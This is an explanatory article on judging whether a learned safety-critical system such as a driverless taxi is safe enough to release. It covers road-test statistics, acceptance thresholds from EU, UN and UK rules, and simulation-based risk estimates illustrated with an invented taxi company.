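# Using simulation-based risk estimates to decide when a learned safety-critical system is safe enough to deploy

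## The release decision and why road miles alone cannot settle it

A learned system gets at least some of its behaviour from training on data, rather than only from rules engineers wrote. Some learned systems can injure people when they go wrong. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include aircraft collision avoidance and automated insulin dosing. Before such a system goes into wide use, its developer or a regulator has to make a release decision, in which they judge whether the rate of serious harm will stay below some limit.

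The obvious evidence that a driverless car is safe is a record of test driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found that this record would have to cover millions and perhaps billions of miles, because serious harm is rare per mile. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and Kalra and Paddock put the rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet can drive for years without a fatal crash. Developers therefore estimate the risk in simulation, where dangerous situations take only computing time to produce.

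In an invented example, a company wants to open a driverless taxi service in one city, where human drivers have 2 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles. It has a trained driving system, some test cars and a simulator, and it must decide whether to let the taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its acceptance threshold is the highest rate of a stated harm at which it would allow release. The human rate is only a benchmark for now, and whether the threshold should equal it or be well below it is a separate judgement.

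### Failures, crashes and injuries

Any claim about the taxis applies only within their operational design domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions they are designed for. Within that domain, a car meets scenarios, which are short sequences of events such as another car cutting in. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "operational scenario distribution" for how often each scenario is expected to occur in real use, and "failure probability per scenario" for the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from that distribution.

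Writers on driverless cars use "failure" for different events. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international software standard, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. A taxi that overlooks a cyclist has failed in this sense even if the cyclist stops in time. A crash may or may not result from a failure of the taxi, and only some crashes cause injuries, so counts of these events can differ widely. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, of which two involved an injury and none a death, according to Kalra and Paddock.

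Companies testing in California also report disengagements, occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Disengagements provide plentiful data, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) warns against using them to measure safety, partly because a company judged on disengagements has a reason to reduce disengagements rather than harm. For the taxi service, the harm is a crash with a serious injury. In the arithmetic below, "failure" means whatever event the assessor chooses to count.

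### What learning changes

Engineers can often work out how reliable a conventional machine is from its parts. They take the measured average time between failures for each part, such as a pump or a relay, and use a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of part failures disable the whole machine, to calculate the machine's failure rate. Khlaaf argues that this method does not carry over to learned models. Hardware parts fail at random, whereas software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure until somebody changes the design. Aviation engineers have long made this distinction. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that, in conventional aircraft, they divide numerical failure targets among hardware items only and rely on the rigour of the development process for software.

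Pai thinks a learned component can have a failure probability. A trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so the only randomness is in which inputs it receives. Its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. His example is a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while the aircraft is taxiing. He uses the aircraft's safety target to derive how often the network is allowed to miss a sign in a single image.

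The two positions are closer than they look. Pai's probability depends on both the model and its surroundings. It could change if the taxi company moved its cars to another city, even if the software stayed the same. People don't usually think of a pump's failure rate as depending on its surroundings in this way.

The company also cannot multiply the reliabilities of separate components unless it has evidence that they fail independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives this caution for systems built from several AI agents, and it applies to a car's components too. Suppose a network reading camera images and another reading laser scans each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. They would both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million only if their misses were unrelated, and heavy rain can degrade both sensors at once.

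Learned models can also respond very differently to inputs that differ only slightly. Khlaaf notes an argument that this lack of robustness may be inherent in the way current neural networks are built. Her point is about machine learning in general, but it affects what a tester can infer from a driving test. If a brake stops a car properly from 30 and from 40 miles per hour, the tester can assume it will do so from 35. But a perception network that recognises a pedestrian in two lighting conditions may still fail in the light between them.

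Retraining a learned system to improve it can also introduce errors on cases that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classification, calls these cases negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases. Suppose the old model misclassifies 500 of 10,000 test images and the new one misclassifies 400, so the error rate falls from 5% to 4%. If the old model classified 150 of those 400 correctly, the negative flip rate is 1.5%, which can't be determined from the two error rates alone.

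Such regressions are common in text classifiers even after the slightest changes to training, according to *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that they can include inputs that a model classifies with high confidence. Retesting only the borderline cases would therefore miss some of them. An update can also leave an answer correct but make it more fragile, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats as a separate kind of regression. All this evidence comes from classifiers, so it does not show how often a retrained driving system gets worse at something, but it does show that a model can improve on average and still get worse on particular cases. Pan and colleagues state as a rule that evidence expires when the model changes. Each retrained version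 is in part a new system, and evidence about the old version cannot simply be assumed to apply to it.

### The failure-free test

How many miles would be enough? The most favourable case is a fleet that drives without a single failure. Suppose that each mile carries the same probability r of a failure, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on any other. The chance that n miles all pass without failure is

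(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

If the true rate were r or higher, a clean record of n miles would therefore have at most about this chance of occurring. The tester picks a confidence level C and asks that the chance be no greater than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r.

After that many failure-free miles, the record excludes a rate of r or more at confidence C. At 95% confidence the numerator is very nearly 3, so the tester needs about 3/r miles. The confidence describes the test, not the probability that the car is safe. As Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above r, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5% of the time.

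Kalra and Paddock apply the test to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To pass, cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A real fleet will have failures, so the task is then to measure their rate. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on a count of x events is roughly 1.96/√x of the count. Reducing that margin to 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human drivers' rate. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles for a test with an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement. Far fewer miles are needed for injuries and for crashes of all kinds.

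| Miles needed, from Kalra and Paddock | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no event, to show at 95% confidence that the rate is at most the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

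These results use human rates for 2013, and a lower human death rate would increase the miles required. A larger fleet would drive the same number of miles in proportionally less time.

The taxi company's benchmark, 2 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles, lies between the rates for deaths and for injuries. By the formula, the service would need to drive 15 million miles without such a crash, which would take the 100-car fleet a little over eight months. A service exactly as safe as the city's human drivers would expect three serious-injury crashes in that distance and would pass the test only about 5% of the time. One that was twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one that was ten times as safe about 74%. A single serious-injury crash would raise the requirement to nearly 24 million miles.

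Testing cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel also exposes people to a risk before anyone knows how large it is. If trained operators sit ready to take over, as they almost always did in the testing that Kalra and Paddock describe, the safety record reflects both the car and the operator. The developer must then estimate what the car would have done without the operator, which already requires a model of events that did not happen.

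### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that miles are independent and that the rate stays constant. A thousand trips down the same quiet street are not independent trials, especially for a model that always gives the same response to the same input. The test miles must also resemble the miles of the planned service, because a clean record on dry afternoons is weak evidence of safety on winter nights.

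Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements recorded between December 2017 and November 2019 by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, four companies testing driverless cars in California. If events arrived independently at a rate that followed a smooth trend, the ratio of observed to expected variation in the monthly counts around that trend would be close to 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling slightly under the model that assumes independence, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero after a correction for the extra variation. Disengagements are not crashes, and a human operator's habits influence them, so the result does not carry over directly to serious injuries. It is still a reason to check the independence assumption before relying on it.

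A constant rate is harder to defend for a system under development. Zhao and colleagues (2020) accept it as a first approximation for some designs, such as those where a simpler safety subsystem that does not depend on learning can stop the car safely, keeping overall reliability steady while the learned parts change. They also note that without such protection, a fatal crash in testing would force a redesign that could make the earlier mileage obsolete. The taxi company would face a similar problem with every update. It could freeze the software until it had driven 15 million miles, or keep improving the software and lose some of the value of the miles already driven.

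### The chain that simulation offers

Simulation replaces the single rare event with a chain of less rare ones. For each type of situation the assessor estimates three quantities and multiplies them, then adds up the results over all types:

rate of harm per mile = sum over situations of (frequency per mile × chance of failure in that situation × chance of injury given the failure).

In the taxi example, the situations are conflicts, meaning situations that lead to a crash unless someone acts. The company needs to know how often each kind of conflict arises per mile, how often its car then crashes, and how often such a crash seriously injures someone. If a conflict arises once every thousand miles, the car crashes in one in a thousand of those conflicts, and one in ten of those crashes seriously injures someone, the result is one serious-injury crash every ten million miles. The company can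 estimate each of these rates without driving tens of millions of miles. When it retrains its software, it can rerun the same simulated conflicts overnight, but it cannot assume that conflicts will arise as often as before, since a car that brakes more sharply gets into different conflicts.

The frequencies turn a collection of tests into an estimate of risk. Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that developers usually choose scenarios because they are difficult, which may be a good way to find faults but does not show how much harm the remaining faults will cause. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each show up, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove many such faults and barely reduce the risk to users.

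He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, whose subject includes medical devices and robots as well as cars, set out what a simulated estimate must allow for. They start from the share of simulated scenarios in which the system fails and add the largest errors that could have crept in. If the total is still below the threshold, so is the real failure rate. The errors arise in three places:

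- the situations modelled, if the simulated city has too few cyclists, say, or drivers who are more courteous than the real ones;
- the sampling, because a limited number of runs may by luck contain too few failures;
- the simulator, if the simulated taxi sees, decides or brakes differently from the taxi on the road.

Their theorem classifies each scenario only as safe or unsafe, so the chance of injury needs a separate estimate, with its own error. Kalra and Paddock had listed simulation among the methods that could supplement road testing, but expected some uncertainty to remain. The taxi company can reduce sampling error by running more simulations. This won't correct a simulator that omits a cyclist or overstates how well the brakes work, and those errors can make a dangerous service look safe.

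## Setting the level of risk that counts as acceptable

An estimate of how often the taxis will seriously injure people is useful to the company only if the company has decided how often is too often. People can agree that the taxis should be "safe" and mean different things by it. One person may be thinking of deaths and another of all injuries, or one may compare the taxis with the average driver and another with a good driver. To set an acceptance threshold, the company has to choose which harm to count, what distance or time to count it over, whose driving to compare the taxis with, and how much better than that driving the taxis must be.

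### What to count

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, a failure-free test that counts them needs about 70 times as many miles as one that counts reported injuries. Counting every crash needs the fewest miles, but most crashes are minor, and a car could have fewer minor crashes than a human driver but a larger number of severe ones. Counting serious injuries is a compromise. The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit that campaigns for safer transport, asked for them to count alongside deaths in its comments on a draft of the European Union's rules. The taxi company counts crashes that cause serious injury or death.

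A crash rate can mislead because some rates count each crash once and others count it once for every vehicle involved. Suppose a city has 2 serious-injury crashes for every 10 million miles that people drive there, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A typical driver is then in 3.6 such crashes per 10 million miles of their own driving. A fleet operator records every crash that one of its cars is in, so it should compare its record with the 3.6. The taxi company's benchmark of 2 per 10 million miles already counts a crash once for every vehicle involved.

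The choice between a limit per mile and a limit per hour also matters. A car in slow city traffic covers few miles in an hour, so a limit per hour allows it more harm per mile than it allows a car on a motorway. Neither measure accounts for how much useful travel a service provides. If 40% of a taxi service's miles are empty runs between fares, it drives 1.67 miles for each mile it carries a passenger. At half the human crash rate per mile, it would still cause 83% as much harm per passenger mile as people driving themselves.

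### The European Union's figure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Such vehicles must be free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. Each manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

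A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), changed several other definitions but not the footnote or the definition of unreasonable risk.

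At an average speed of 50 km/h, the footnote's figure converts to

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 50 km per hour = 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per km.

The rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁹ per km at 25 km/h and 1 × 10⁻⁹ at 100 km/h. The 50 km/h figure is about 0.32 deaths per 100 million miles, just under a third of the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The two figures come from different countries and periods, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how strict the footnote is.

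To show at 95% confidence that a system meets this figure, the formula for a failure-free test requires 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death. That is 1.5 billion km at 50 km/h, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. The EU's small-series scheme, which still applies to driverless taxis, lets a manufacturer register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. Even if all 1,500 drove without a break, the test would take more than two years. The calculation also assumes that each fatal crash kills one person. If the average were two, the same number of deaths would come from half as many crashes, so the test would have to be twice as long.

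The amendment takes a different approach to automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission requires these cars to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A no-collision rule is at least conceivable at that speed because the car can stop within a few metres. On ordinary roads some crashes are unavoidable, so somebody has to decide how many to accept. The European Transport Safety Council holds that public authorities should set the acceptable level, but the regulation leaves most of that decision to the manufacturer.

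### The competent and careful driver

Other rules define acceptable risk by comparison with a human driver instead of giving a number. UN Regulation No. 185 would require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". It cannot take effect before about the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and they have six months to object. The draft becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among its supporters.

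The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supports the UN's parallel global regulation but objects that the phrase describing this driver does not define a baseline or explain how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, also wants demonstrable and enforceable standards, and thinks regulators should judge the system as they would a driver. Both groups want a clearer test, though for different reasons.

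The vagueness is partly deliberate. UNECE, the UN body that drafts vehicle rules, bases its rules for automated driving systems (ADS) less on strict pass and fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. A co-chair of the drafting group explains this approach in meeting reports that accompany UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal for that guidance, would make each manufacturer explain how it had determined and applied the standard. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, which is a model of how a good driver would respond, or a set of behaviours.

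The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft safety principles, sets the standard at "careful and competent" human drivers. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. An assessor would judge the vehicle by its behaviour, looking at how well it controls its motion, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts with other road users and adapts to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the country's training programme for driving examiners.

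The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Deployments in Britain will be too small in the short to medium term to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision statistics only become available after the decision to authorise it. The government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. But a car could pass every behavioural test and still fail badly in a situation the examiners did not think to include, which is a particular worry with learned systems.

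The UK government's consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026), and the government does not appear to have published its response by early October. Lightwood told Parliament that the final statement of safety principles would come before it in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

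### Numbers from aviation and industry

People who want a stricter limit for driverless cars sometimes cite aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. European and American guidance for large aeroplanes applies this figure to each catastrophic failure condition, a fault or combination of faults that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

Regulators derived the figure from the accident record. Large aeroplanes used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour.

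The 10⁻⁹ figure is the allowance for one kind of fault, so comparing it with the crash rate of a whole car is a mistake. The total budget equals the figure in the EU footnote, but it counts accidents that may each kill hundreds of people. It also leaves out pilot error, whereas in a driverless car the driver's errors are system faults. Aviation engineers also apply these numbers only to hardware, so no learned system has ever passed a test based on them.

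IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns one of four safety integrity levels to each safety function, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical reactor or the interlock on a factory machine.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or continuous use) | Chance of failure on each demand (functions in rare use) |
|---|---|---|
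| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The bands limit failures, which are more common than injuries, so an engineer starts with a tolerable rate of harm and works back to a failure rate. If a factory will tolerate 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from a machine, and one in ten dangerous failures of its interlock would kill someone, the interlock must fail dangerously less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which puts it in level 3. For software, the level determines how rigorous the development must be, and the developer does not have to measure a failure rate.

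### The rules behind the numbers

French railway engineers follow a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The new system can therefore be worse in some respects if it makes up for this in others. Aviation's risk budget and the EU's definition of unreasonable risk come from the same reasoning.

British safety law has a more demanding rule, that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. An operator must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the taxi company's 100 cars drive 22 million miles a year and have one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles, or about 2.2 crashes a year. An extra set of sensors would prevent a tenth of them and cost $100,000 a year, or about $450,000 for each crash prevented. If preventing a serious-injury crash is worth more than that, the company should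 fit the sensors, even if it has already met its threshold. British regulators usually combine this rule with an upper limit, above which they will not tolerate a risk however expensive it is to reduce.

Positive risk balance is the idea that automated driving should cause less total harm than the human driving it replaces. In 2017, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving recommended it as a condition for licensing. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains a version of it. The UK government says the Act requires principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

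A fleet can meet one of these two aims without meeting the other. One that drives as well as a careful person could still add to the total harm if it drew passengers away from trains, while a worse-driving fleet could reduce the total if it mostly replaced trips by drunk drivers.

### The human benchmark moves

All these comparisons need a human crash rate, which depends on how it is calculated. In the taxi company's city, the overall rate is 2 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles. Suppose that 40% of the driving is on an urban motorway with a rate of 0.5 and the rest is on streets with a rate of 3. Suppose also that the police miss a fifth of serious-injury crashes, and that impaired drivers account for 2% of the miles and 30% of the crashes. The table applies each adjustment separately to these invented figures.

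| Human driving in the invented city | Serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving, from police records | 2.0 |
| City streets only | 3.0 |
| Urban motorway only | 0.5 |
| All driving, with the missing crashes added | 2.5 |
| All driving, without impaired drivers | 1.4 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest. A taxi service with a rate of 1 would be three times as safe as human drivers if it drove only on streets, but twice as dangerous if it drove only on motorways. Comparing the taxis with drivers in another city or in the surrounding countryside could change the result just as much. The company should choose a benchmark before seeing its results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one its taxis beat.

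Driverless taxis record almost everything that happens to them, whereas human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Comparing the raw figures therefore makes the taxis look worse than they are, while correcting the human figure by too much makes them look better than they are. Under-reporting is less of a problem for serious injuries than for scrapes, which is another reason to count serious injuries, but it still occurs. The UK government notes that some British police forces have had trouble collecting collision data, so local comparisons may be unreliable even where the national trend is sound.

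Whether to include impaired drivers in the benchmark depends on values as much as data. Drunk drivers belong in it if the aim is to reduce total harm, because they are part of the traffic that the taxis would replace, but not if the aim is to hold the taxis to the standard expected of a responsible driver. Under the stricter approach in the draft British principles, any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and circumstances, and from people who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the traffic rules.

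Crash records do not identify careful drivers. An analyst can remove drivers who failed a breath test, but few drivers admit to having looked at their phone, and nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. A reference driver, which is a model of how a good driver responds, avoids this problem. Under the European Commission's rules, for example, a driverless car turning across traffic should not make approaching drivers brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, assuming they take 1.5 seconds to react. Such assumptions are easy to test in simulation, but they do not show how often real drivers crash. A car that outperforms the reference driver has therefore driven well in the situations tested, but its rate of harm remains unknown.

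### Objections to a single net figure

Total risk can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose that, of the 2 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles in the invented city, 1.4 injure people in cars and 0.6 injure pedestrians or cyclists. For the taxis, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. The taxis halve the total rate but raise the rate for pedestrians and cyclists by a third, and these people don't get the benefit of the ride. The draft British principles rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and the European Commission's regulation forbids giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than that of people inside it.

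The company could set a separate limit for pedestrians and cyclists, but this would take more evidence because each group's crashes are rarer than crashes overall. Showing at 95% confidence that the taxis injure pedestrians and cyclists no more often than human drivers do would take 50 million miles without such a crash, compared with 15 million for the overall human rate. Adding limits for more groups would make the criterion fairer but would also make the company depend more on a model, because it could not check a limit for every group by driving alone.

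Another objection is that negligent driving by a taxi is unacceptable even if the fleet's crash rate is low. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone cannot defend himself by pointing to an excellent record, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to. The draft global regulation would accordingly forbid the system's driving from causing collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that this is unachievable because sensors can be obscured, people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. It would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk.

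The Alliance is right that no developer can promise zero collisions. A developer can still treat some conduct, such as running red lights, as a defect to be fixed regardless of the crash rate. A rule about conduct is therefore a useful addition to a limit on harm, but it cannot replace the limit, because a car that obeys every rule may still be bad at avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

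The British government's main objection to a numerical threshold is practical, since the harm takes years to measure. This is a strong argument against requiring a measured injury rate before release, but a weaker one against setting a threshold at all. A company that forecasts its crash rate in simulation needs something to compare the forecast with. A stated threshold also helps outsiders judge later whether the forecast was any good, and makes a disappointing result harder to explain away.

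### The cost of waiting

A strict threshold can also lead to more deaths, because people keep driving themselves while the company tries to meet it. The UK government uses this argument against a standard higher than careful and competent driving. It expects that British requirements beyond the UN's would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits, but it does not estimate how long the delay would be.

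Suppose the taxis would replace 100 million miles of human driving a year and have half the human crash rate. If human drivers would have 20 serious-injury crashes over that distance, the taxis would have 10, so each year of delay would add 10 crashes. If the company waited two years to bring the taxis' rate down to a quarter of the human rate, total crashes would be higher than with immediate release until the end of the sixth year, when the two totals would be equal. After that, the total would be lower with the delay. If the taxis would have improved just as quickly in service, waiting would never lower the total.

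However, the number of crashes avoided depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. If half the taxi miles replaced walking or bus journeys, assumed here to carry no risk, the taxis would have 10 crashes and prevent 10, so delay would cause no additional crashes. The effect of delay also depends on fleet size. A first fleet of 100 cars covers about 22 million miles a year, so holding it back for a year would result in about two more serious-injury crashes. The claim that delay leads to thousands of deaths is about mass deployment and is a much weaker argument for releasing a first service early.

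The calculation also assumes that the company knows the crash rate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the taxis crash at half the human rate and a 40% chance that they crash at a rate 50% higher than human drivers. The expected number of crashes is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 a year, which is still below the 20 for human drivers. Expected harm alone would therefore justify release, despite a 40% chance of making the roads more dangerous. Many people would refuse to take that risk on behalf of pedestrians who had no say in it. The harm caused by delay is a reason not to set the risk threshold needlessly low, but it doesn't determine how sure the company must be that the taxis meet it.

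A stricter standard might not slow the spread of the technology. The UK government cites a report by DG Cities, a British urban innovation company, which found that holding driverless cars to a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. The European Transport Safety Council wants standards to become stricter over time, with periodic reviews. This would let early services start under a limit they can meet without making that limit permanent.

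### The taxi company's threshold

The company sets its acceptance threshold at half the human rate, which is 1 × 10⁻⁷ serious-injury crashes per mile, or one per 10 million miles. Matching the human rate would leave the city no safer, and that rate includes drunk drivers. The threshold is also below the rate for unimpaired drivers, 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the taxis would have to be safer than them too. It is above the motorway rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, so a service that ran mainly on the motorway would need a lower limit.

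The company will allow for errors in the simulation when it calculates its estimate. The margin excludes them because including them would count the same uncertainty twice.

At an average of 25 miles per hour, the threshold equals 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ serious-injury crashes per hour. That is 25 times the figure in the EU's footnote, which counts only deaths. Taxis that met the threshold would also meet the EU's figure if they caused no more than one death for every 25 serious-injury crashes, so the company also needs to know how severe its crashes are likely to be. To show by driving alone that it had met the threshold, the company would need 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash. A service ten times as safe as the city's drivers would achieve that only about 55% of the time.

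## Modelling what the system will meet and how badly failures injure

The taxi company now needs an estimate to compare with its threshold. In symbols, the rate R of serious-injury crashes per mile is a sum over the types of situation its cars will meet:

R = Σᵢ fᵢ × cᵢ × sᵢ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of situation i per mile, cᵢ is the chance of a crash in that situation, and sᵢ is the chance that the crash causes a serious injury. The frequencies come from recorded driving, the crash probabilities from simulation, and the injury probabilities from records of past crashes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the same calculation over every scenario in the operational design domain.

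The company estimates that its cars will meet one conflict per 1,000 miles, crash in 5 × 10⁻⁴ of conflicts, and seriously injure someone in 10% of crashes. Multiplying these gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ serious-injury crashes per mile, half the threshold. The table divides this invented estimate among three types of conflict.

| Conflict with | Conflicts per million miles | Chance of a crash | Chance that a crash injures seriously | Serious-injury crashes per million miles |
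|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead or cutting in | 800 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5% | 0.005 |
| A crossing or turning vehicle | 150 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 10% | 0.015 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist | 50 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 20% | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 0.050 |

Pedestrians and cyclists account for 5% of the conflicts but 60% of the serious-injury crashes. Doubling any one of the three inputs in their row would raise the total to 8 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The overall 10% chance of injury is an average over crashes. If the company mistakenly averaged over conflicts, it would get 4.5%, because most conflicts are of the mildest type, and its estimate would fall by more than half.

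### From recorded driving to a risk per hour

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has published a worked version of this calculation. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) proposes it as a way to judge the risk that remains when a vehicle goes on the road. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) gives the full case study, which tested an adaptive cruise control with a human driver ready to take over. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The system tested follows fixed rules and is not learned, but the method needs only the outcome of each simulated run, so it would work the same way for a learned system.

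The recordings came from 20 experienced drivers who repeatedly drove a 50 km route of urban roads, rural roads and motorways, for 63 hours in total. Their car carried three radars and a camera. Software labelled what each nearby vehicle was doing, such as braking or changing lane, and then searched for combinations of labels. For example, it recognised a cut-in when a vehicle changing lane became the one directly ahead.

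De Gelder and colleagues (2021) then described each event by two or three numbers. For a cut-in, these were the speeds of the two cars and the gap between them as the other car entered the lane. They fitted a probability distribution to the recorded values for each type of event. Together with the frequencies, these distributions give an operational scenario distribution for these situations. They drew 10,000 combinations of values from each distribution and simulated the car's response, then ran more simulations that concentrated on the dangerous combinations. They used the impact speed in each simulated crash to calculate the chance of a moderate or worse injury.

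| Situation | Times recorded | Frequency per hour | Injury risk per hour, driver ready to take over | Injury risk per hour, no driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Another car cuts in | 297 | 4.71 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Approaching a slower car | 291 | 4.62 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column is each situation's frequency multiplied by its injury probability without a driver. Together, the three situations would cause one moderate or worse injury in about 43,000 hours with the driver, and one in about 2,900 hours without. Much of the apparent safety came from modelling an attentive human, whom a driverless taxi does not have. The estimates are also rough. For the slower car, the standard error was almost as large as the estimate.

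The drivers made their recordings in daytime and good weather. When de Gelder and colleagues (2021) limited the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, as might happen on a slippery road, the risk from a braking car ahead rose about 50-fold. To include this risk in the total, an assessor must know how often roads are slippery. Multiplying the risk by that frequency is correct only if slippery roads don't also change how often or how hard the car ahead brakes.

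The frequencies weren't steady either. Hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution when events arrive independently at a constant rate, but a statistical test rejected that distribution for all three situations. The rate probably depends on the road, the driver and the time of day. The average of 4.71 cut-ins per hour therefore applies to that mix of roads, and a taxi service with more motorway driving would need a different figure.

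Three situations are also far from a complete list. De Gelder and colleagues (2021) suggest starting with an existing set of 67 categories and expect complex domains to need more. Some events fit two categories, such as a car that cuts in and then brakes, so adding up the categories counts them twice. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the risk from the listed categories, but it excludes the risk from any that are missing. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a separate limit on the harm from each type of scenario. With 67 types, a system could meet every limit and still cause up to 67 times that much harm overall, so the taxi company applies its threshold to the total.

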